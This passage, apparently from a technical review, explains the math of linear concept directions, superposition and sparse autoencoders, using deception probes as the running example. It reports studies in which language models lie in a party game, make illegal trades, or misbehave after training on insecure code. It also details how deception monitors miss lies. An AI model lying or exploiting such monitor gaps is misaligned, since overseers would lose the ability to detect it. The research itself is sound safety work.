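If a text has the activation (a, b), the three scores are a, a + b and a − b. The probabilities are in the ratio 1 : eᵇ : e⁻ᵇ, whatever a is. With b = 1 they are about 24%, 67% and 9%. Marconato and colleagues add a cosine wave to the first coordinate, which bends straight lines of activations into wavy ones without changing any prediction.

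Much larger changes can also leave the predictions the same. Suppose that the first coordinate, a, is 1 for deceptive texts and 0 for honest ones, so a probe on it detects deception perfectly. Another model could set a to 0 for every text and make the same predictions, but no probe on that coordinate could detect deception. The predictions do determine the second coordinate, b, once the token vectors are known.

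Marconato and colleagues generalise the theorem to cover such cases. They discard the part of each activation that has zero dot product with every token difference, and the part of each token difference that has zero dot product with every activation. They then prove that two models give the same predictions if and only if an invertible linear map relates the remaining parts of their activations, and a matching map, which preserves all the dot products, relates the remaining parts of their token differences. They call this relation extended linear equivalence.

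The number of dimensions left over is the model's effective complexity, and it must be the same in both models even if their activation vectors have different numbers of entries. In the three-token example, it is 1. A model with one number per activation, f(x) = b, and token vectors 0, 1 and −1 makes exactly the same predictions.

### Properties that hold in all equivalent models or none

The extended theorem lets Marconato and colleagues work out which linear properties every model with the same predictions must share. They define a concept through a question that someone could append to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" Write s for the text and s + q for the text followed by the question. The model represents the question linearly if there are a matrix A and a vector a such that

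f(s + q) = A f(s) + a

for every text s, at least along the directions that distinguish the relevant answers. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" after the question are then

f(s + q) · (g(yes) − g(no)) = w · f(s) + b

where w = Aᵀ(g(yes) − g(no)) and b is a constant. So a linear probe on the text alone can predict how the model would answer if someone asked.

The "all or none" theorem states that if one model represents a question linearly, so does every model with the same predictions, provided the directions involved lie in the part of the space that affects predictions. The spanning condition guarantees this. Under that condition, f(s) = M f′(s), so the score w · f(s) equals (Mᵀw) · f′(s), and the probe Mᵀw on the other model gives every text the same score.

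For deception, the question might be "Is the speaker lying?" This definition depends on the model's answer, which may be wrong. A model that always answered "no" about its own lies could still represent the question linearly, and the resulting probe would give the same wrong answers. The argument with M is more general because it applies to a probe for any label, including labels that a researcher has checked against the facts.

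Next-token prediction only partly determines whether directions are parallel. In many models, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is roughly parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that two such steps are parallel, within the part of the space that affects predictions, exactly when the log-ratio of one pair's probabilities is a fixed multiple of the other's after every text. Outside that part, the vectors can differ arbitrarily between models that make the same predictions, so the steps may be parallel in one model but not in another.

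Yet plots of whole vectors from real models often show parallel steps, which large distortions would hide. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the models may meet the spanning condition, or that the training method and architecture may favour more regular solutions than equal predictions require. In the second case, some of the regularity would come from how models learn, which this theorem does not cover.

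### Why the condition does not guarantee a deception direction

The spanning condition concerns tokens and texts in general, so it can hold even if a particular concept has no direction of its own. Suppose each of a model's activations consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for French text and 0 for English. The second starts at 0 and goes up by 0.5 for deception and by 0.5 for role-play. French news reports at (1, 0) and English con-man stories at (0, 1) span the plane, and the token differences can span it too. But a lie in an ordinary English email and an honest character in an English play are both at (0, 0.5), so no probe on these activations can tell them apart.

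In this case, the all-or-none result implies that every model with the same predictions will also fail to separate the email from the play at its last layer. Retraining from a different random start would not help unless it changed the predictions.

Even when deception and role-play have separate directions, the theorem does not identify them. If one model stores deception in the first number of its representation and role-play in the second, another model can mix both concepts into every number and still make the same predictions, so predictions alone give no reason to prefer one set of axes. Identifying each concept's direction, up to order and scale, requires extra information, such as suitably paired texts.

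The guarantee also covers only texts on which the models agree. Step 3 of the proof works on one text at a time, so if two models agree on con-man stories but not on business emails, the linear map holds for the stories and may fail for the emails. A deception monitor is most useful on unusual texts, where separately trained models are perhaps least likely to agree.

### Adding assumptions about concepts

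To connect activations to concepts, a theory has to include assumptions about concepts. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, assume that hidden concepts generate both the text and the next token. They then derive an approximate formula for the last layer:

f(x) ≈ A c(x) + b

The vector c(x) lists the log-probability of each value of each concept, given the text. For deception, it would contain the log-probability that the text is deceptive and the log-probability that it is not. The matrix A mixes all these numbers into the activation, and b is constant.

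The formula rests on three conditions:

- The token differences span the space.
- The text leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts.
- The likely concepts do not change much from one next token to another.

Low uncertainty is plausible for simple concepts. Liu and colleagues tested 27 of them, defined by word pairs such as male and female forms or English and French translations. In the 1.4- and 2.8-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, the uncertainty remaining after a linear probe was mostly below 0.15 bits, where a coin toss has 1 bit. Low uncertainty seems much harder to reach for deception, because a text often gives no sign of whether the writer believes it, while its language is obvious.

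Even if all three conditions hold, A is unknown, and many combinations of A and c(x) produce the same activations. The problem is worse if there are more concepts than dimensions. Liu and colleagues narrow the possible combinations by assuming that only a few concepts are active in each text. The components found by the best version of their method had an average correlation of about 0.70–0.80 with probes trained on labelled examples of the 27 concepts. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, reached about 0.60–0.70.

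These correlations are encouraging, but they come from concepts that are easy to label and to vary one at a time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only the linear mixture and does not guarantee that each concept can be uniquely recovered.

### Checking the condition in real models

Liu and colleagues also tested the part of the spanning condition that concerns tokens, in Pythia models with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Because there are too many combinations of tokens to try them all, they sampled a large set, chose one token as the reference and computed the other tokens' differences from it. They then used a greedy procedure to select differences that were as independent of each other as possible.

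Finally, Liu and colleagues computed the singular values of the matrix of chosen differences, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes. A value of zero would mean that a dimension is missing. In all three models, the largest several hundred values were high and declined smoothly, and only the last few were very small. The token differences therefore fill the space or come very close. This checks only half of the condition, because they did not run the same test on the activations.

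Passing the test also reveals little about how varied the training corpus is, so the name "diversity condition" is misleading. Liu and colleagues repeat an argument by Roeder and colleagues that token vectors with random starting values and random updates have zero probability of missing a dimension exactly. By the same reasoning, an untrained model with random token vectors would pass.

The small singular values still matter in practice. If the token differences extend only 0.01 along some axis, moving an activation by 10 units along it changes the log-ratio of two tokens' probabilities by at most 0.1, or about 10% in relative probability. In theory the predictions determine the activation's position along that axis, but a slight error in them leaves it almost unconstrained.

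### Earlier layers

The proof depends on the simple step from f(x) to the probabilities, so it does not apply to the middle layers, where most steering happens. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes identifiability for the middle layers as an open problem.

A later layer can undo what an earlier one did, so networks with the same predictions can represent a concept differently. Suppose one network has the activation (a, b) at a middle layer, while another has (a, b + a²) there and subtracts a² at the next layer. Their predictions are the same. If deception raises a by 1, it always moves the first network's activation by (1, 0). It moves the second network's activation by (1, 1) when a starts at 0 and by (1, 3) when a starts at 1, so no single steering vector fits both cases. Whether a transformer could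 learn exactly this depends on its layers, but equal predictions don't rule it out.

A middle layer may also contain information about deception that later layers drop because it does not help predict the next token. So for most probes and steering vectors, evidence that a direction exists has to come from experiments on the layer in question.

### When predictions are only nearly equal

Separately trained models practically never give identical probabilities. Marconato and colleagues point out that even perfect training might not make them match, because the number of dimensions limits what a model can express. The exponential in the formula also gives every token a nonzero probability, but some continuations never occur in real text.

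The standard measure of how far one model's predictions are from another's is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one text it is

Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)]

summed over all tokens, and the result is then averaged over texts. Next-token training in effect minimises the KL divergence between the corpus and the model. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes while their activations are far from linearly related.

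The construction starts with a model whose activations form clusters, each pointing towards the vector of its most likely token. A second model shuffles the clusters and their token vectors in the same way, so both models give the highest probability to the same token after every text. Lengthening all the token vectors raises that probability in both models, which makes their predictions converge without changing the activations. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between their predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two sets of activations, never rose above 0.001.

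This can happen because KL divergence gives very little weight to unlikely tokens. If a token has a probability of one in a million in one model and one in a trillion in the other, it adds only about 0.00001 to the divergence. But its log-probability differs by almost 14, and the activations are a linear function of log-probabilities. Language has many such tokens, since most texts have only a few plausible continuations.

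Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar shuffling in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the correlation between their activations was only 0.55, so similar performance does not guarantee similar activations. This is not an example of the theorem, though, because the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1. The networks also had only two dimensions for ten classes, which makes different arrangements more likely.

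### A stricter measure of closeness

Other measures of closeness do give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the models' logits, the scores f(x) · g(y) before they become probabilities. They first shift each model's scores to average zero for each text. The squared logit distance is the sum of the squared differences between the models' shifted scores over all tokens, averaged over texts, so unlikely tokens count as much as likely ones.

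A small logit distance ensures that the activations are close to a linear map of each other. The bound divides the distance by the smallest singular value of the token differences, so it is weak for models that barely meet the spanning condition. There is also a bound for concepts. If a linear probe gives a concept's probabilities exactly in one model, the best probe in the other model has a KL divergence from them of at most

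½ k² D²

where D is the logit distance and k measures how large a combination of token vectors is needed to build the original probe. A concept that depends on a delicate combination of many tokens has less protection than one that lines up with a few.

A small KL divergence can guarantee a small logit distance only if no token's probability falls below some minimum τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. To guarantee a squared logit distance below 1, the KL divergence would have to be about 0.00000004 or less.

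Nielsen and colleagues tested the practical difference through distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's probabilities. The teacher classified synthetic bird images into 33 classes and had also learned 33 visual attributes, such as the colour of the crest. Its activations had ten dimensions. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher, and others minimised the squared or absolute differences between logits. The researchers then fitted linear probes for the attributes.

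| Model | Accuracy on bird classes | Probe accuracy on attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% |

Guessing would give 3% accuracy on the attributes, so the student trained on KL divergence lost nearly all the attribute information that a linear probe could recover from the teacher, even though it predicted the class most accurately. The other students kept most of that information. The activation has only ten dimensions, so the 33 class scores can determine all of it, including the parts that don't affect which class scores highest.

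The comparison is not a pure test of the theorem, because the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. The KL student's training may just have gone less well. Matching logits also has a drawback, since a teacher's scores for very unlikely tokens may be mostly noise, which the student would then copy. The experiments used images and synthetic data, and Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work. Until someone tests language models, it would be unwise to assume that a deception probe still works after distillation because the student's answers look the same as the teacher's.

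In practice, separately trained networks often resemble each other more than these worst cases suggest. In the 2025 experiments, Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks, with layers 16 to 256 units wide, on an artificial classification task. The wider networks had more similar activations and more similar predictions, using a measure that also counts unlikely labels. Larger language models may also be more similar to each other, but this would be because of how they train, since a low prediction loss alone does not guarantee the similarity.

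## More concepts than dimensions

Each concept in the worked examples so far could have had a dimension of its own, but real models have more concepts than dimensions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers and whose vocabulary has more than 128,000 tokens. At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another in that space, so many of the token vectors must overlap, even before we count abstract concepts such as deception.

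In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, and some method can still recover the concepts. Any two of these concepts still have different directions, but a probe for one also responds to others, and steering with one also changes others.

### How overlapping directions interfere

Suppose an activation h is a sum of concept directions w, each of length 1 and multiplied by the strength a of its concept. The simplest way to read concept j is to take the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction:

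w_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (w_j · w_i)

The first term is the true strength of concept j. The sum runs over all the other concepts and gives the interference from those that are present in the text and overlap with concept j.

For example, a model might store three concepts in two dimensions, with deception at (1, 0), role-play at (−0.5, 0.87) and anger at (−0.5, −0.87). The directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) uses this arrangement to show that the damage from this overlap depends on how many concepts are active.

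| Concepts in the text | Deception score | Role-play score | Anger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Deception and role-play | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is present, all the interference is negative, so setting negative scores to zero (a common step in neural networks, called a ReLU) removes it. When two are present, each concept's score is half its true strength. When all three are present, they cancel out. An angry lie told in role-play then has the same activation as a text with none of the three concepts, so no probe, however complex, can tell the two texts apart.

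Such failures are rare when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. If each concept appears independently in 1% of texts, 97% of texts contain none of the three and 2.9% contain exactly one, so the scores after the ReLU are exact for 99.97% of texts. All three appear together in one text in a million.

In the earlier two-concept example, a probe could ignore role-play by being at right angles to it. Interference limits this remedy here. The direction (0.87, 0.5) ignores role-play but responds to anger as strongly as to deception, with the opposite sign, so an angry lie scores zero. In d dimensions, a probe can be at right angles to at most d − 1 concepts with independent directions. Interference also affects steering, since adding the deception vector to an honest role-play text halves its role-play score.

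A good probe score does not rule out such overlap. In another example from Shi and colleagues, a model stores two concepts on a single axis, one as +1 and the other as −1. The best linear formula recovers only half the variation in either concept's strength, however rare the concepts are. Adding a ReLU raises this to 99% if each concept appears independently in 1% of texts. At that frequency, a linear probe for either concept has an AUROC of 0.995 even without the ReLU, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Either concept is therefore easy to detect, even though steering towards one always means steering away from the other.

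### When a few active concepts can be recovered

Sparse coding is the study of how to recover a few active components from a mixture. Its basic conditions involve three quantities: the number of dimensions, d; the largest number of concepts active at once, k; and the overlap, c, which is the largest absolute dot product between two different directions.

If every concept is either absent (0) or present (1), an absent concept scores at most kc and a present one at least 1 − (k − 1)c. A cut-off at 0.5 therefore classifies every concept correctly if

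kc < ½

A related condition guarantees that only one set of at most k active concepts, with their strengths, can produce a given activation:

(2k − 1)c < 1

To see why, suppose that two different sets gave the same activation. Subtracting one from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero, so the other directions would have to cancel the one with the largest weight. There are at most 2k − 1 others, and each can cancel at most a fraction c of it, so they can't cancel it completely if (2k − 1)c is below 1. In the three-concept example, c is 0.5, so the guarantee covers only one active concept.

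The overlap c cannot be arbitrarily small. For N concepts, a result called the Welch bound gives

c ≥ √[(N − d) / (d(N − 1))]

With 100,000 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, c is at least 0.0153, so the cut-off rule can be guaranteed to work for at most 32 active concepts at once. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. If the directions are random, the interference from k active concepts is usually about √(k/d), which is 0.16 for 100 concepts. Errors are larger in texts whose concepts all happen to push a score the same way.

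More elaborate methods can recover more, such as searching for the strengths a_i that reproduce the activation exactly and have the smallest total size, Σ|a_i|. Shi and colleagues report that the number of dimensions this search needs is roughly proportional to k log(N/k), if every combination of a few directions keeps approximately its expected length. A single linear readout that works for every combination needs nearly k² dimensions. An activation can therefore contain a concept that no linear probe reads reliably.

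All these results depend on the researcher already knowing the directions. Nobody knows them in advance for a trained model, and a good recovery method does not by itself reveal them.

### When concepts occur together

The calculation showing that interference is rare also depends on concepts being independent. If every lie in the corpus occurred in angry role-play, then every lie in the three-concept model would have the activation (0, 0). Training on such a corpus would presumably produce a different arrangement.

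Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this with words from real text in place of artificial, independent concepts. They took the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". Each training example covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded only which of the words appeared. There were about 1.6 million examples. A small network then had to compress each list of 10,000 zeros and ones into far fewer numbers and reconstruct it. For word i, it computed

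ReLU(‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i)

where f is 1 for a word that is present and 0 otherwise, w is the direction the network learns for the word, and b is a constant. The sum over other words is interference again, but now it can help. If "December" appears, "Christmas" is more likely to appear too, so an overlap between their directions adds useful evidence.

In the extreme case, two words always appear together. The network can give both the same direction, with a squared length of 0.5. When both words are present, each score receives 0.5 from its own word and 0.5 from the other, which adds up to the correct value of 1. The total squared length is 1, compared with 2 for two separate directions of length 1. But if one word appears alone, both words score 0.5, so the scores don't identify which word is present.

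Weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of a network's weights, favors the shared arrangement because its penalty is smaller. In general, the penalty is about one unit per word for separate directions, but it can be about one unit per dimension for an arrangement that relies on correlations. A tight limit on dimensions has a similar effect. When Prieto and colleagues compressed the words into 200 numbers, words of related meaning formed clear clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 numbers and came back when the researchers added weight decay. Language-model training also commonly includes weight decay.

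The network reconstructed some words poorly without the words that usually appear with them. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, it reproduced more than half of the variation in real passages but almost none when it received the word alone. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. If a model similarly represents deception partly through concepts that usually accompany it, a probe could work well on typical lies but miss a lie that appears without those concepts, as one in an ordinary email might.

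This is only an analogy, because the network reconstructed word lists and did not predict text. The effect also varied between words. With 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover more than half the variation for only the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU. Geometric structure can also arise without correlation. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to answer questions such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver, using city pairs chosen so that no cities were correlated. It still arranged the cities as a map, because coordinates help with the task. Nearby directions are therefore weak evidence that two concepts occurred together in the corpus.

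### Whether retraining gives the same arrangement

Correlation can also make separately trained networks more alike. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks to add up the evidence for each of several classes and name the class with the most. The networks had fewer internal dimensions than classes, so the class directions had to overlap. For each kind of data, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starts. They then computed the cosine similarity between every pair of class directions in each network and measured how well these similarities correlated across networks.

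| Relation between inputs | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Classes active in pairs | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| All classes correlated in a circle | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

In the last row, neighbouring classes on the circle were often active together, so every class had a definite position relative to all the others. Networks that make the same predictions can still have different angles between their directions, as the theorem on next-token prediction showed, so this agreement must come from the data together with how the networks learn.

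The arrangement affects which attacks work. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a model's inputs that causes a wrong answer. In these networks, the most efficient attack from one class to another changes each input in proportion to the dot product of that input's direction and the difference between the two class directions. Stevinson and colleagues searched for attacks, and the attacks they found closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. An attack built for one network also fooled another in 5% of cases with uncorrelated inputs, 33% with pairs and 98% with the circle. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

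Image classifiers trained from scratch also agreed, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 on four sets of photographs. But natural data does not always determine the geometry. The agreement disappeared when the researchers started from a network already trained on millions of images, which then classified almost perfectly. The researchers think the networks trained from scratch agreed because they confused the same classes, such as cats and dogs.

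Prieto and colleagues found that correlated concepts ended up close together, while Stevinson and colleagues found that paired classes moved to right angles. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. A related word is useful evidence for a network that has to reproduce every word, but overlap makes it harder for a network to compare two classes and choose between them. Next-token prediction could favor either arrangement, depending on whether the two concepts call for the same continuation.

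A reproducible direction for deception is therefore not necessarily separate from the directions for other concepts. If the corpus nearly always combines deception with role-play, every training run might produce the same blend of the two. Independent concepts have the opposite problem. They can be easy to separate within each model, but the angles between their directions can differ across models.

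### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition by learning a long list of directions from activations alone, without labels. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs with 16,384 entries, called features, on a middle layer of GPT-2. An SAE processes an activation h as follows:

1. It computes a score for each feature, W_enc h + b_enc.
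2. It sets most of the scores to zero. The remaining positive numbers, z, are the strengths of the active features. Gerasimov and colleagues mostly kept the 64 largest scores for each token, a method called TopK.
3. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training adjusts the matrices W and constants b to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + α · penalty(z)

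The first term is the reconstruction error. The penalty, often the sum of the strengths, discourages the SAE from using many features at once, and α sets the penalty's weight. TopK limits the number of active features directly.

Each feature therefore has one set of weights that detects it, much like a probe, and a separate direction that the SAE adds back, much like a steering vector. To find out what a feature means, researchers usually ask a language model to describe the texts that activate it most.

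### Why the list of features is not unique

An SAE's objective can favour a mixed direction even when the model stores two concepts separately. Suppose that deception appears only within role-play. With deception as the first coordinate and role-play as the second, plain honest texts are at (0, 0), honest role-play is at (0, 1) and deceptive role-play is at (1, 1). An SAE can reconstruct all of these perfectly with either the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) or the features (1, 1) and (0, 1). Deceptive role-play activates two features in the first pair but only one in the second. If all directions have length 1, its total activation falls from 2 to 1.41, so the second pair has a lower sparsity penalty.

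The "deception" feature then has the diagonal direction from the con-man example, and the role-play feature is inactive whenever the role-play contains a lie. Shi and colleagues review a general version of this effect, known as absorption. It can occur without superposition, since this model has two dimensions for two concepts. Including plain lies, at (1, 0), in the data would rule out the second list, because an SAE can add its directions but not subtract them. But an SAE with a third feature could still reduce the penalty by giving deceptive role-play its own direction.

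Absorption also occurs in real models. In Gemma-2-2B, one SAE feature was active on most words starting with "s" but not on "short", which activated a feature specific to that word instead. A deception monitor with similar gaps could look accurate on the examples that activate it most and still miss whole kinds of lies.

A sparse autoencoder with too few features tends to merge correlated concepts, and one with too many can split a single concept. In an artificial dataset with two true features, a randomly constructed list of 1,000 directions did better on the training objective than the best list of two. Extra information about what changes between texts can narrow the range of features an autoencoder might learn, and sparse shift autoencoders get this information from paired texts.

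### Agreement between SAEs

If an SAE found the model's own list of concepts, retraining it from a different random start should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared between runs of a large SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B. TopK SAEs shared fewer features between runs than an older type that penalises the sum of feature strengths.

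Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement in their smaller SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their random initialization, and a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Most features were either stable, reappearing in nearly every run, or unstable, reappearing in almost none. Removing the stable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and more likely to respond to word fragments or punctuation.

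Many of the unstable features together filled similar regions of activation space in every run, which suggests that the SAEs learned the same region but with different axes within it. A group of features may therefore be more reliable for monitoring than any single one.

The test for a match was also fairly loose. Gerasimov and colleagues counted two features as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 46 degrees between them. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would usually be much further apart. But pure deception at (1, 0) and the diagonal at (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so they would count as the same feature. A feature that reappears in every run may therefore combine deception with a different amount of role-play each time.

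### SAE features against supervised probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features make better inputs for a probe than raw activations, which is possible even without a unique list of features. They used four settings where SAE features might especially help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. In all four, probes on SAE features did better on some datasets but worse on average than logistic regression on raw activations. Adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary ones did not consistently improve the combined predictions either.

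Shi and colleagues describe a similar result from a comparison across 500 concepts in two Gemma models, where several supervised methods beat single SAE features at detection. For steering, the difference of means scored 0.239 and SAE features 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 2, while simply asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Later work improved SAE steering considerably by choosing features with labelled examples, so part of the weakness lay in choosing the wrong feature. (Researchers have also used SAEs to remove noise from ordinary steering vectors.)

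These comparisons cover concepts the researcher can already name and label. An SAE may still help find concepts nobody thought to look for, but this was not tested.

### Features for deception and harm

SAEs produce features that look relevant to safety. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic researchers found features whose descriptions included deception, power-seeking and dangerous content, and increasing some of them changed the model's output as expected. But these were selected successes with hand-tuned steering strengths, as Shi and colleagues note, so they don't show how often such a feature detects a real lie.

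A plausible description is also weak evidence. In one test of how well descriptions predict when features are active, trained SAEs scored 0.90, compared with 0.87 for SAEs with directions frozen at random values.

Deception labels performed poorly in their most direct test so far. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put 38 models in a party game where the player with a secret role could win by lying about it. All 38 lied at least once. In a Gemma 2 model, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy was reliably active. The researchers also adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B. None stopped the lying when turned down fully, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

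These experiments were small, with 2 to 30 trials per model in the game. The labels may also describe a different concept from the one the researchers wanted. A feature that is active on stories about betrayal could represent deception as a topic, and a model doesn't need that feature to lie about its own role.

The same study had more success with unlabelled features in an insider-trading scenario. The overall pattern of feature activity differed between prompts that led a Llama model to make the illegal trade and prompts that led it to refuse. But the features that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns", so they may have tracked how much a prompt resembled a real trading task.

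*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports a clearer separation. It compared activations for the same kinds of factual claim under instructions to answer truthfully or deceptively, and picked the two features that differed most at each layer. At two layers, these features separated the two conditions almost completely. Some separation is expected because the features were chosen for how much they differed. The instruction and the deception also changed together, as in the con-man example, so the features may detect the instruction to lie rather than the deception itself.

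In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) avoided relying on labels by training deception probes on all the SAE features of Gemma-2-27B. These probes performed about as well as probes on ordinary activations, so the SAE kept most of the usable information about deception but did not isolate it any better. The similar scores don't show that either kind of probe is reliable, because probes in the same study often failed on kinds of lie absent from their training data.

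Minegishi and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, argue that training a model on a narrow task can strengthen harmful features if their directions overlap with those the task uses. They tested this by training on a mixture of secure and insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Removing the half of the examples closest to toxicity features reduced Gemma-2-2B's misaligned answers from 87 to 57. This was better than removing examples at random and about as good as asking a language model which ones to remove, so the directions were informative about harm.

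## Paired texts that give each concept its own direction

A sparse autoencoder that learns from single texts can easily blend deception with role-play if the two usually occur together. Paired texts provide more information, because subtracting one text's activation from the other's cancels whatever the texts share. If the texts differ only in deception, the result is the deception direction. But such pairs are hard to write, because making a character dishonest usually also changes the facts, the tone or the likely harm. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) point out in *I Predict Therefore I Am* that even human annotators struggle to write sentences that differ in exactly one concept.

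According to a theorem in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026), text pairs that change several unknown concepts at once can be enough to recover a direction for each concept, as long as different pairs change different sets of concepts. Under that condition, nobody has to write pairs that each change only one concept.

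### Activation differences

Joshi and colleagues describe a text by a list c of numbers, one for the strength of each concept, and assume that the final-layer activation z is a linear function of this list:

z = A c

Each column of the matrix A is the direction of one concept. For a pair of texts, the difference between the activations is

Δz = A Δc

where Δc is the concept shift. It has a zero for every concept that is equally strong in both texts, so those concepts drop out. A model may store far more concepts than it has dimensions, but the theorem only concerns the varying concepts, which are those that change in at least one pair. The topic, for example, can differ from one pair to the next and still drop out if both texts in each pair share it.

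Suppose one unit of deception moves activations by (1, 0) and one unit of role-play moves them by (0.6, 0.8). If deception rises by 2 and role-play by 1 between two texts, their activations differ by (2.6, 0.8). The researcher sees only this vector and doesn't know which concepts changed or by how much.

### Why a linear guarantee is too weak for steering

A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) estimates Δc from Δz. Its encoder multiplies Δz by a matrix and adds constants to produce a list of numbers, ideally one for each varying concept. Its decoder uses another matrix and more constants to turn the list back into Δz. Ordinary SAEs set negative numbers in the list to zero, but an SSAE keeps them, so it can represent a concept becoming weaker between two texts as well as stronger.

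Training minimises the reconstruction error, but accurate reconstruction alone does not separate the concepts. Joshi and colleagues prove that the decoder of a perfect autoencoder equals A L, where A now has only the columns for the varying concepts and L is an unknown invertible matrix. Each decoder column can therefore be a mixture of all the varying concepts.

For instance, let deception be (1, 0) and role-play (0, 1), and let the decoder columns be (1, 1) and (0, 1). This decoder can reconstruct any shift. If deception rises by 2 and role-play by 1, the difference (2, 1) is twice the first column minus the second. But a researcher who steers with (1, 1) adds as much role-play as deception. With labels, the researcher could fit a probe that undoes the mixture by combining the learned numbers. Undoing it for steering requires knowing L, and learning L takes pairs that each change a single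 concept, which the method was meant to avoid.

### The sparsity constraint and its assumptions

The SSAE therefore also limits the average number of nonzero values in the learned list to at most β per pair, where the theory sets β to the true average number of concepts that change. Joshi and colleagues prove that every optimal solution then identifies the varying concepts up to permutation and scaling, so each decoder column is the direction of exactly one concept, but the columns' order, lengths and signs are unknown. A researcher can identify a column's concept by steering with it and reading the output.

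The proof rests on five assumptions:

- Linearity: activations are a linear function of concept strengths, so a change in deception always moves them along the same line.
- Injectivity on the varying concepts: different concept shifts always give different activation differences. This takes at least as many dimensions as there are varying concepts, and no varying concept's direction can be a weighted sum of the others.
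- Spanning shifts: the concept shifts in the data span a space with one dimension for each varying concept. (The spanning condition for next-token prediction concerns the model's own vectors instead.)
- Support variability: for each varying concept, every other varying concept changes in some pair where that one stays fixed.
- Continuous shifts: among pairs that change the same concepts, the sizes of the changes vary continuously, and no fixed equation links them.

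Linearity, injectivity and spanning shifts are enough for the guarantee up to L. Adding support variability, continuous shifts and the limit on nonzero numbers makes it possible to separate the individual concepts. The proof would also work with a weaker assumption than continuity, namely that among pairs that change the same concepts, every weighted sum of the changes has zero probability of being zero.

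### Three concepts and four sets of pairs

We number the concepts deception (1), harm (2) and role-play (3), and write {1, 3} for a pair of texts in which deception and role-play change but harm does not. To check support variability, we take each concept in turn, look at the pairs in which it stays fixed, and ask whether each of the other two changes in at least one of them.

| Kinds of pair in the data | Changes while deception is fixed | Changes while harm is fixed | Changes while role-play is fixed | Support variability |
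|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3}, {2} | Harm | Deception, role-play | Harm | Fails |
| {1, 3}, {2}, {1} | Harm | Deception, role-play | Deception, harm | Fails |
| {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} | Harm, role-play | Deception, role-play | Deception, harm | Holds |
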